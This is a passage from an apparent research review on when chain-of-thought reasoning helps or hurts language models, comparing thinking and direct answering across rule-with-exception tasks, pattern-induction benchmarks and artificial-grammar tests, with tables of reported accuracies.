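| Zhao and colleagues | Science, two misleading notes | Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 77.0% |
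| Zhao and colleagues | Science, no notes | Hunyuan-7B | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Science, two misleading notes | Hunyuan-7B | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Tang | Puzzles | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Tang | Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |

The palindrome results show the clearest harm from thinking. Thinking helped Qwen3.6-27B when the prompt had no examples, but hurt it when there were one or four. With four examples, the published figures imply that the model got 55 of 800 strings right only with thinking off, and 2 right only with thinking on. Its errors were mostly failures to recognise true palindromes. As in the vehicle task, direct answering worked better when the context included solved examples. However, the definition of a palindrome has no exceptions, and the examples don't contain the answers to later questions. Another model, Gemma4-31B, did about equally well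 with thinking on and off on the tasks it had nearly mastered.

Like the climate rule, the misleading notes give the model a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues found that with two of these notes, the benefit of thinking almost disappeared for Qwen3-8B and became a small loss for Hunyuan-7B. They describe thinking as reinforcing the errors. Accuracy did fall further with thinking on, by 19 points instead of 11 for Qwen3-8B, but from a much higher starting point. The notes are also false, whereas the climate rule is true of most vehicles.

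Only Tang's puzzles really involve exceptions. For example, walking is usually the sensible way to cross a street, but not when the purpose of the trip is to return a car. Thinking helped both models overall on these puzzles, though not on every kind. GPT-5.4 lost 13.3 points on "negation/exception logic", a category that seems highly relevant here. But each category had only five questions, and the scores fit three attempts at each, so the drop is a difference of two answers out of 15. The paper mentions ten attempts per question in one place but 300 responses per model in another, which for 100 questions is also three attempts each.

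The puzzles also differ from the vehicles in how a model can recognise an exception. More thought should help with the rental-car question because the question contains everything a model needs to see that the usual advice fails, but a model can't work out that a particular jungle vehicle is in Class A by thinking about jungles.

### What the thinking switch really changes

Turning thinking off doesn't necessarily produce direct answering. *BrainBench* didn't limit the models to short replies, so a model with thinking off could still write out its reasoning before answering. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with thinking off, with 24% accuracy, and 11,394 tokens with it on, with 63% accuracy. Thinking clearly helped, but the model was also reasoning with it off.

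Further training can blur the difference even more. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies models trained with their thinking switched off, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Much of the improvement came from the models starting to use behaviour from the thinking mode. A good score with thinking off may therefore come from reasoning that has moved into the visible answer. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem on the vehicle task by limiting direct answers to 10 tokens.

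Larni and colleagues point out that the switch affects the conversation format and output length as well as the amount of reasoning, and that some of the models they compare also differ in their training data. They treat the switch as a user's choice and don't claim that it isolates the effect of the reasoning text.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, took a different approach and compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families, all with 3 to 9 billion weights. Using GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses, some of them to questions with images, they measured how often a model reached the right answer despite making at least one mistake in its reasoning:

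| Test | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| Specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA2) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Reasoning models recovered from mistakes more than twice as often on mathematics, but less than half as often on the logic questions. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that a model can answer many of the logic questions by quickly recognising their form. None of the three tests is about rules with exceptions.

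Their labels also show that training to reason encourages models to consider alternative hypotheses. The reasoning models did so in 22–52% of responses, depending on the test, compared with 4–18% for the ordinary models. Responses that considered alternatives were only about one percentage point more likely to be correct, but this is a correlation, and models may consider more alternatives when a question is hard. The results suggest that a reasoning model given the vehicle task would come up with more possible rules, which helps only if it also rejects the wrong ones.

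### Longer reasoning and tempting features

Thinking can vary in length as well as be switched on or off. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning made reasoning models less accurate. In one setup, they asked for more or less thinking, for instance by setting a token budget. In the other, they let the model reason freely, collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

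The most relevant of their tasks was to predict students' grades from details such as hours of study and sleep, and level of stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Without examples or reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study time. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. A longer rationale left more room for features that sound important, much as GPT-4o's reasoning covered every feature of a vehicle except the plate.

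Several models did not show this effect. With controlled budgets and no examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved, and Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear trend. When the models chose how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

Adding 8 or 16 labelled examples to the prompt, each giving another student and their grade, made every model's predictions more accurate, and longer reasoning mostly stopped making them worse. Gema and colleagues read the rationales and found that the models looked for the most similar students among the examples and used their grades as a guide. This is close to lookup, but with approximate matches and done in writing. So writing a rationale doesn't necessarily make a model rely on general rules, even without a steering prompt.

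That is the best reason in these studies to think that a later reasoning model might learn the vehicle list. After the first pass, every vehicle has an exact match in the context, which should be easier to use than a similar student. But GPT-4o had those matches too, and it still levelled off. The grade examples also fit a model's likely prior that study time matters most, whereas the labels of the vehicle exceptions contradict the rule that the descriptors suggest. Some students depart from the study-time trend, but they aren't exceptions to a rule in the same sense, because no other feature gives their exact grades.

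In another task, the models had to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematical statements, so the answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with long reasoning. When Gema and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1 reason freely with five distracting statements, it was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. The models' rationales included the simple answer as a possibility, then returned to the distractions.

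A variation of the task shows that familiar wording can mislead models. One prompt mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in a well-known probability puzzle, but the question was only how many rooms there were. Models often tried to solve the puzzle instead of answering "one". Adding distracting statements helped o3, apparently by making the puzzle harder to recognise. GPT-4o may have made a similar mistake when it connected "Class A" with commercial vehicles.

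*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats the comparison of shorter and longer answers on four other benchmarks. Without distracting material, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. When distracting material was added, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model that is already failing at a problem may write more. Gema and colleagues' study provides better evidence because the researchers set the token budgets. In that study, longer reasoning reduced accuracy for some models and tasks, but the effect was less consistent.

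Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high as the models reasoned for longer, so the results above don't show that reasoning models generally do better with less reasoning.

### No published rerun of the vehicle task

None of these studies uses a task structured like the vehicle list. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the vehicle task on a model from 2025 or 2026, although a brief search could miss one. We therefore don't know whether later models still level off at 80% when they reason.

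The related evidence is mixed. Reasoning models found fewer special rules in the games, and longer reasoning sometimes led models towards plausible but unhelpful features. But models compared labelled students in their rationales without being told to, and thinking modestly improved the scores of the two newest models in these comparisons, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on puzzles about misleading defaults. GPT-4o scored 39.7% on those puzzles, 31 points below GPT-5.4 with thinking off, so GPT-4o's failures may not carry over to later models.

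A rerun would need to control what stays in the conversation, because many chat systems remove a reasoning model's earlier thinking and keep only its final answers. If a reasoning model learned the list in such a system, it might have succeeded because its earlier thinking was removed, not because it reasoned better. The test suggested earlier for GPT-4o, which deletes old rationales, would therefore need a matching run that keeps the reasoning model's earlier thinking.

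## Pattern tasks without exceptions, where direct answering still led

The vehicle experiment had no version in which the climate always gave the right class, so it can't show that exceptions are why chain-of-thought prompting did worse. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 language models 8,594 problems without exceptions, and direct answering still did better.

Each problem shows the model a few inputs with their outputs, then asks for the output of a new input. A single rule, y = f(x), produces every output, including the one for the test input. The model has no exceptions to memorise, and it can't look up the answer because the test input hasn't appeared before.

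The problems came from nine existing datasets. Accuracy, averaged over the models, was:

| Dataset | Task | Demonstrations | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid of symbols | 2–10 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | Transform a smaller grid | 2–8 | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 1D-ARC | Transform a single row | 3 | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | Supply the missing symbol in a row | 2 | 17.3% | 7.4% |
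| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 3 | 44.6% | 38.8% |
| SCAN | Turn English commands into action sequences | 5–8 | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| MiniSCAN | Translate made-up words | 14 | 20.9% | 17.2% |
| COGS | Turn English sentences into a formal notation | 10 | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | Turn English sentences into an artificial language | 4 | 37.7% | 34.2% |

Direct answering led on all nine datasets, by 5.10 percentage points on average. The gap was wider on the four datasets of grids and symbols (6.4 points) than on the four that involve translating text (3.7 points). On COGS and List Function, the gap grew as Zheng and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15.

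CoT beat direct answering in 16 of the 142 model-dataset pairings. Ten of those were on SCAN, MiniSCAN or SALT, and the largest gain was GPT-4o-mini's on SCAN, from 51.0% to 57.4%. More elaborate reasoning prompts did worse than plain CoT. A version of ReAct, which alternates thoughts with actions, scored 8.02 points below direct answering, and a version of Tree-of-Thought, in which the model imagines three experts comparing their steps, scored 9.64 points below.

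Some of the gap may come from the reply format. Both prompts required JSON, and the CoT prompt required separate fields for the rationale and the answer. Gemma 2 27B scored 16.6% on RAVEN with direct answering and 1.1% with CoT, a drop that could reflect badly formatted replies as well as wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many replies they couldn't read.

### A rule that fits none of its examples

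One List Function problem has these demonstrations:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 | 41, 0, 89 |
| 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 | 22 |
| 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 | 53, 73 |

The rule is to keep everything after the first zero. The first demonstration contains two zeros, which rules out "everything after the last zero". For the test input 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, the correct output is 53, 40, 93.

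Zheng and colleagues gave this problem to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and asked it to reason, write its rule as a Python function and then answer. The model proposed going through the list and, whenever a number is larger than the next one, outputting the next one, or the next number that isn't zero. Its function fails on all three demonstrations, returning 18, 41, 89 for the first. On the test input the function returns 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model then gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93.

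The model evidently didn't get its answer by running its own function. It also can't have checked the function properly, since any of the three demonstrations would have exposed the mistake. This leaves open why the written rule was so poor and where the right answer came from.

### Distance between the demonstrations and the answer

A possible reason for CoT's lower scores is that the rationale separates the demonstrations from the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on six models by changing the order and content of the text:

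| Condition | Order of the text |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | Demonstrations, question, answer |
| CoT | Demonstrations, question, rationale, answer |
| Filler | Demonstrations, question, meaningless text, answer |
| Rationale moved forward | Rationale, demonstrations, question, answer |

As filler, the models recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, or counted down from a number between 50 and 400. The filler ran from about 150 to 1,200 tokens, while a typical rationale took 150 to 500. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer, except with the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to start from 200 or 400.

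A sonnet contains no wrong ideas about the pattern, so the loss in accuracy must have another cause. The obvious one is the distance the sonnet puts between the examples and the answer. However, the models had to produce the filler themselves, and switching from the puzzle to reciting and back may also hurt accuracy. Inserting ready-made filler at the same point would separate the two effects.

In the other test, Zheng and colleagues collected the models' rationales, had GPT-4o-mini remove any final answers, and placed the remaining text before the demonstrations. The models then answered directly, and did substantially better than with ordinary CoT but worse than with no rationale.

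This result also fits the distance explanation, but the test both moved the rationales forward and removed the answers stated at the end of them. Under ordinary CoT, a rationale often ends by stating an answer just before the final answer, so the model can easily copy it even when it is wrong. Testing the shortened rationales in their usual place would show how much the move itself helped.

Distance doesn't fully explain why direct answering led. On MiniARC and COGS, the models scored higher after writing filler than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so something in the content of the rationales must have made the answers worse on those datasets.

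### Finding a rule and applying it

A model that solves a pattern problem in writing has to find the rule and then apply it. Zheng and colleagues tested the two steps separately on List Function and MiniSCAN. In one test, six models saw the demonstrations and had to state the rule. In the other, they received the true rule and had to apply it to the test input. To check the stated rules for List Function, the researchers ran each model's Python function on all available inputs. For MiniSCAN, another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the rules and agreed with human judges 97% of the time.

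The models were consistently worse at finding rules than at applying them. On List Function, the share of problems on which a model did both correctly was close to its accuracy with CoT, as one would expect if models answer by finding a rule and then applying it.

On MiniSCAN, however, the models managed both steps on only 5.32% of problems but answered 16.65% correctly with CoT. Even if they answered every problem in the first group correctly, those would make up less than a third of the correct answers. The models must have reached the rest in some other way, or found a rule while answering that they missed in the separate test.

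A wrong rule can also give the right answer by luck. In the MiniSCAN example that Zheng and colleagues print, every output word is "gloiark", so a mistake about word order would not change the answer. The output should also have six words under the stated rules, but the answer marked correct has five.

### Explicit and implicit reasoning

Zheng and colleagues explain these results by dividing CoT into two processes. In explicit reasoning, the model writes out a pattern and applies it. Implicit reasoning happens inside the network without appearing in the text, as in direct answering. They propose that both contribute to an answer under CoT, but that the explicit part often supplies a wrong rule and the distance the rationale creates weakens the implicit part. On their account, direct answering does better because it avoids both problems.

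The paper estimates how much explicit and implicit reasoning each contribute by taking the problems a model solved with CoT and checking how it had done on them in two other tests. Explicit reasoning counted as successful if the model had stated the right rule, and implicit reasoning if it had answered correctly without a rationale. Cases in which only implicit reasoning succeeded were 7.5 times as common as the reverse on List Function and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN.

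These ratios are less informative than they look. "Implicit only" will outnumber "explicit only" on any set of problems where a model often answers correctly but seldom states the rule, regardless of what happened when the model used CoT. The ratios show that direct answering and CoT tend to succeed on the same problems, but not that the same internal process produced both answers. The Llama example is better evidence for implicit reasoning because the wrong rule and the right answer appear in the same reply.

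Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, intervened inside the network. A hidden state is the set of numbers that a model computes internally at each token. They copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into the prompt for a direct answer, and recorded which ones led to the correct answer. From these successes and failures they worked out a direction for each question, then turned the direct prompt's last hidden state towards it once, before the model wrote anything. The average results over 25 tasks were:

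| Model | Direct | CoT | Direct, with the adjusted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% |

On these tasks, CoT beat ordinary direct answering by more than twenty points in both models. So direct answering isn't better in general, even for small models from the families that Zheng and colleagues tested. The last column shows that the models could often reach the right answer with about a tenth of the text CoT used. This method isn't a practical substitute for CoT, because Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answers to sort the hidden states.

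### Reasoning models on the same patterns

Reasoning models can propose a rule, test it and try another, which should help them find the rule, the weaker of the two steps. But they also write much more, which puts more text between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested three reasoning models on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. Averaged over the three datasets, QwQ-32B scored 13.5%, o1-mini 18.7% and DeepSeek-R1 26.8%. Four ordinary models answering directly scored between 22.5% and 28.4%.

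Zheng and colleagues conclude that long reasoning doesn't overcome the limits of CoT on these tasks, and at best matches direct answering at a much higher cost. Their results for DeepSeek's two models, which both have 671 billion weights, allow a more favourable reading:

| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3, direct | DeepSeek-V3, CoT | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniARC | 27.5% | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| COGS | 30.8% | 14.0% | 24.0% |
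| RAVEN | 21.1% | 9.0% | 27.6% |
| Average | 26.5% | 12.8% | 26.8% |

Chain-of-thought prompting halved V3's accuracy. R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason, scored about as well overall as V3 did when answering directly. Compared with V3's direct answers, R1 was worse on COGS, better on RAVEN, and ahead by two problems out of 149 on MiniARC. So a poor result for prompted reasoning doesn't imply an equally poor result for a model trained to reason. However, R1 did worse than V3 on the special chess rules that Jin and colleagues invented.

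### From a handful of demonstrations to thousands

Zheng and colleagues used at most 15 demonstrations, while Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) used up to 2,048 in *MIR-Bench*. *MIR-Bench* took functions from programming exercises, ran them on generated inputs, and asked models to predict the output for a new input. It compared two prompts on 3,000 problems, ten for each of 300 functions that Yan, Ling and colleagues expected to become easier with more examples. One prompt required an analysis before the answer, and the other allowed only the answer.

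For most of the 15 models, the forced analysis lowered accuracy, and the gap grew with the number of examples. The exceptions were GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's two o1 models. The o1 models reason before their visible reply under either prompt, so the comparison doesn't apply to them. GPT-4o-mini is the only real exception, which is puzzling because CoT made it perform worse on eight of the nine datasets in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

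When the prompt allowed either direct answers or written reasoning, all 15 models were more accurate when they answered directly. GPT-4o, for instance, got 54.0% of its direct answers right, compared with 48.8% of its reasoned ones. This is weaker evidence than the forced comparison, since a model may reason mainly on hard problems.

Yan and colleagues suggest that examples are better for teaching a model to answer directly than for teaching it to write a rationale. If the hidden function returns the larger of two numbers, every example shows how the inputs relate to the output, and a transformer may be able to learn this relation without putting it into words. The examples do not show the reasoning between input and output unless someone adds rationales. This idea would explain why extra examples help direct answering more than chain-of-thought prompting, but Yan and colleagues did not test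 it.

They also tested something close to exceptions by giving some examples outputs that belonged to other inputs. Most models lost little accuracy when fewer than one example in eight was wrong, and many still did reasonably well when three quarters were. A model could safely ignore the wrong examples because the test always followed the true function. In the vehicle task, however, the exceptions recur on every pass and the model has to get them right. Yan and colleagues didn't compare direct answering with CoT on the faulty examples, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes such examples more harmful.

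In another test, six models wrote the function as Python code, which a computer then ran. Their scores were compared with those from the prompt that let them choose whether to write out reasoning. At each of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 examples, Mistral-Large-2 did better with code, by 3 to 10 points, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, by 3 to 7 points. Mistral-Large-2 had written out some reasoning for three quarters of its answers to the open prompt, so its gain may be better evidence of how code compares with reasoning in ordinary prose than of how it compares with direct answering.

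### Acting on a rule without stating it

A text game called Hero's Journey provides further evidence that models can behave correctly without being able to state a rule. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *The Curse of CoT*, designed eight tasks in which the player, a warrior, must use accounts of earlier quests to work out what a new one requires. The player buys a weapon, travels to a castle and fights its guardian, and a wrong choice wastes the whole attempt.

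In one task, the guardian's class decides what size of weapon works, so a ranger might require a standard weapon and a captain a colossal one. The exception is a guardian whose role is "chirurgeon", an old word for surgeon, who requires a great weapon whatever the class. This exception is predictable because it applies to every guardian with that role.

The main score combines how often a model succeeds with how few attempts it needs. If n is the number of attempts that trying every option would take, and t is the number the model used, its efficiency is

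(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

This is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last. The final score multiplies the success rate by the average efficiency of the successful games. On the chirurgeon task n is 4, so a player who tried the four sizes in random order would score about 0.36. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

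| Player | Game score | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Llama-4 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Humans | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Gemini-3.1-Flash did much better than guessing, but it never stated even part of the rule. All seven human players, who tried only one version of each task, stated this rule correctly.

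Implicit knowledge of the rule could explain the successes, but Zheng, Misra and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some of them. The model may copy a weapon from the earlier accounts, which include at least two chirurgeons of different classes, both defeated with a great weapon. A model that uses this loose form of lookup, finding the most similar guardian and buying the same weapon, will often be right without having any general rule.

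Other results from the game favour explicit rules. Across the 48 model-task pairs, models that stated the rule better tended to play better (a rank correlation of 0.54). Zheng, Misra and colleagues also tried four methods of improving play with GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. ReAct made no difference on average, but having the model propose a rule and revise it against counterexamples raised the average score by 0.059, and having it cycle through forming, applying and revising hypotheses raised it by 0.097. On the chirurgeon task, the counterexample method raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.33 to 0.65 but did not improve GPT-5.4-mini's, which was already high.

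Reliable gains came only on tasks about choosing the right item. None of the methods clearly helped on tasks about the order or number of steps. The study doesn't compare CoT with direct answering either, but it suggests that written rules are more useful when the model tests them. Llama didn't test its function for the list of numbers.

### Small models that write a program first

Writing out a rule worked better still in a study of three small models. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, used grid puzzles in the style of ARC. They trained models to produce either the finished grid or a Python function, which a computer then ran on the test grid:

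| Model | Grid | Python function |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 33.7% | 59.0% |
| T5Gemma, about 2 billion weights | 0.0% | 16.1% |

Stating the rule first was better for every model. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite on grids, but this method differs from CoT in ways that help explain why. The computer applied the rule without error, so the model only had to find it. The model also never had to produce an answer after a long rationale, which removes the problem of distance. Nishat and colleagues had also trained the models on such puzzles, whereas the models in *The Curse of CoT* had only a few demonstrations.

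Adding reasoning in ordinary language had mixed effects. When Nishat and colleagues added written descriptions of the grids and the transformations, T5Gemma's score at producing grids rose from 0.0% to 15.6%, while the two Qwen models' scores fell by one or two points. With Python functions, the descriptions lowered Qwen3-1.7B from 52.3% to 42.4%, lowered T5Gemma by 3.5 points and made almost no difference to the other Qwen model. A rule that a computer can run therefore seems to help for different reasons than a prose explanation does.

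The models also learned only narrow skills. Qwen3-1.7B reached 54.4% on new puzzles from the families it had trained on, but never more than 3.5% on the original ARC evaluation puzzles. Its success with Python is weak evidence about how a model would handle an unfamiliar kind of rule.

### How much of the vehicle delay needs no exceptions

CoT can do clearly worse than direct answering even when the rule has no exceptions, at least in ordinary models from 2025 and earlier. Some of its deficit on the vehicle list may therefore come from this general disadvantage rather than from the exceptions.

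GPT-4o classified new vehicles better with CoT than without it, and did worse with CoT only when the vehicles were repeated. On the pattern tasks, every test item was new, yet CoT was usually worse. The rule "cold means A, warm means B" is easy to put into words, while many grid transformations are not, so a model that reasons in words may have a better chance of finding a useful rule for the vehicles. This fits the finding that models are worse at stating rules than at applying them.

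A rough calculation shows how far a general cost could go towards explaining the later passes. GPT-4o averaged 38.7% on the nine datasets with direct answering and 33.5% with CoT. We can read this as a loss of five percentage points, or as the loss of about one correct answer in seven. Now suppose that a model looks up every vehicle perfectly from the second pass on, except for errors of this size that fall on vehicles at random:

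| General cost of CoT | Accuracy per vehicle | Chance of a perfect pass | Mean passes, with a cap of fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Five points | 95% | 60% | 2.7 |
| One correct answer in seven | 86% | 22% | About 5 |

With CoT, Claude 3 Opus needed 5.5 passes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 6.4. A general loss from CoT near the top of this range could explain most of their delay, even if exceptions played no special role. *The Curse of CoT* tested neither model, so the loss for them could be quite different.

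GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes, far more than either estimate, so random errors of this size can't account for its delay. With both steering prompts, GPT-4o learned every list while reasoning, so distance alone can't explain the delay either. The cause must persist from pass to pass, such as a mistaken rule.

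## Tasks on which the ranking changes

From the second pass on, every question in the vehicle task is one the model has already seen answered. Suppose instead that only a share r of the test items have appeared before with their correct labels, and the rest are new. A model that relies on lookup gets every repeated item right and has to guess the new ones. With two equally common classes, its expected accuracy is

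r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5r

A surface rule that is right for 80% of items scores 0.8 whatever r is, so the two strategies tie at r = 0.6. A model that uses rule plus exceptions gets the repeated items right and applies the rule to the new ones, for an accuracy of r + 0.8(1 − r), or 0.8 + 0.2r:

| Share of items seen before | Lookup with guessing | Surface rule | Rule plus exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
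| 0% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 65% | 80% | 86% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 95% | 80% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Rule plus exceptions always does at least as well as the rule alone or lookup alone. With two equally common classes, a rule with accuracy p ties with lookup when the share of repeated items, r, is 2p − 1, so a 90% rule is better than lookup until four items in five are repeats. More classes also favour the rule, because guesses are less often right. With ten equally common classes, an 80% rule ties with lookup at about r = 0.78.

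The vehicle experiment covers only the two ends of this table. Chain-of-thought prompting did better on the first pass, when every vehicle was new, and direct answering did better on later passes, when every vehicle was a repeat.

### Exceptions that repeat and labels that change

The calculation assumes that an odd label stays the same. Now suppose that someone redraws each vehicle's label every time it appears, giving it the class that fits its climate with a probability of 80% and the other class with a probability of 20%. The surface rule still scores 80%. A model that copies the vehicle's last label is right if both labels fit the climate or if neither does:

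0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A learner that uses the rule plus exceptions, treating a vehicle as an exception whenever its last label broke the rule, gives the same answers as one that copies the last label, so it also scores 68%. Taking the majority of a vehicle's last three labels scores about 74%, and the majority of the last five about 77%, but remembering more labels can't raise the score above the rule's 80%.

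In both situations, eight vehicles follow the rule and two break it on the first pass, so a learner can't yet tell which situation it is in. It usually can after the second pass. If the exceptions are fixed, the same two vehicles break the rule again, but if the labels are redrawn, the chance that exactly those two break it is 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.7%.

In many real datasets, each item appears only once. If a payment that looks ordinary is labeled "fraud", the payment may be an unusual fraud, which a model should remember, or the label may be a clerical error, which the model should ignore. The vehicle task always rewarded remembering the odd labels, so it can't show how chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering compare when those labels are mistakes.

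### Finding a rule among wrong examples

In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples of a hidden rule per problem and warned them that some might be wrong. In the main comparison, one of the ten was wrong. The model had to write the rule as a Python function, and a problem counted as solved only if the function returned the correct output for each of ten new inputs.

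Some of the rules were additions in an unusual number base. In base 8, for example, 25 + 36 is 63, and a wrong example would give the ordinary decimal answer, 61. Others were ciphers. The Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and the keyboard cipher replaces the alphabet with the order of keys on a keyboard. The remaining rules transformed lists of numbers. The share of problems solved was:

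| Hidden rule | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | DeepSeek-V3, direct | DeepSeek-V3, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 7 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Addition in base 8 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 83% |
| Addition in base 9 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Caesar cipher | 75.3% | 85% | 24.3% | 80.5% |
| Atbash cipher | 34.7% | 20% | 15.3% | 26% |
| Keyboard cipher | 3.7% | 4% | 15.7% | 5% |
| Lists of numbers | 36.9% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 52% |

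CoT led in 12 of the 14 comparisons. The wrong examples didn't cause this lead, since the ranking was the same with ten correct examples, except for GPT-4o's near-tie on the keyboard cipher. Wrong examples didn't clearly hurt direct answering more than CoT, or the reverse. On the ciphers and lists, direct answering lost 6.8 points on average with one wrong example, and CoT lost 4.5. That difference comes entirely from DeepSeek-V3's direct answers on the Caesar cipher, which fell from 50% to 24.3%. Without that result, the average losses are 4.0 points for direct answering and 4.5 for CoT.

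On the lists in *The Curse of CoT*, direct answering led CoT by 44.6% to 38.8%. Models there had to give the output for a new list, whereas here they had to write the rule itself, and CoT led for both models. The kind of answer required is a plausible reason for the reversal, although the studies also used different models and numbers of examples. Drafting the rule first may help because a Python function has to spell it out. A model answering directly here also can't look up the answer, because no stored label would be correct.

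Reasoning sometimes led the models to a familiar rule instead of the correct one. GPT-4o misidentified base-7 and base-9 sums as base-8 sums or as decimal sums with a constant added, and models described the Atbash and keyboard ciphers as Caesar shifts. This tendency may explain why CoT lowered GPT-4o's score on Atbash. It also resembles the model's interpretation of "Class A" as commercial vehicles.

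Li and colleagues also tested a method in which a model proposes rules from random subsets of the examples. The rule that fits the most examples is kept, and the model revises it using the examples it doesn't fit. With this method, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 51% on base 8 and from 20% to 52% on Atbash. The method works well with noise because some subsets contain no wrong examples and a true rule should fit nine examples out of ten. On the vehicle list, the method could easily settle on the climate rule and discard the two exceptions.

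Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 Atbash problems without a wrong example and 65 with one, but 15 answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Some of these answers might also have changed between two identical runs.

### Five more tasks that people do worse when they think aloud

Liu and colleagues chose the vehicle task together with five others on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking can hurt people. The models' results on those five were much more varied. The table gives the change in accuracy from direct answering to CoT, in percentage points, for the five models tested on most of the tasks:

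| Model | Letter strings | Faces | Logic | Apartments | Tilted cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −23.1 | −12.8 | +40.7 | +1.3 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.8 | −3.0 | +2.3 | +12.0 | −4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −8.0 | −14.4 | −3.9 | +9.3 | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −6.1 | −11.4 | −5.0 | Not tested | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −8.8 | Not tested | +26.0 | −32.7 | Not tested |

Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor direct answering gave any model better results on every task. The logic column uses the largest of three sets of sentences, and the apartment column averages results across three levels of difficulty.

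### Letter strings from an artificial grammar

A finite-state grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from start to finish spells out a string. Psychologists have found that people can learn to recognise strings from such a grammar without being able to say how they do it. In some studies, people did worse when they were asked to look for rules.

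The models saw 15 strings from one grammar and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the others had one letter changed to break them. The 100 grammars gave 4,400 questions, on which guessing would score 50%. CoT lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, and that of every other model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell. On a sample of 440 questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7% right, while GPT-4o got 94.0% when it answered directly.

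A rationale may have little to do with the grammar. In one printed failure, GPT-4o had to judge the string DGBDQC, which was valid. It wrote that all the sample strings had seven letters and rejected this one for having only six. In fact, nine of the 15 samples had fewer than seven letters, and five of those had exactly six. Looking at pairs of neighbouring letters would have been a better method, since all five pairs in the string (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occur in the samples.

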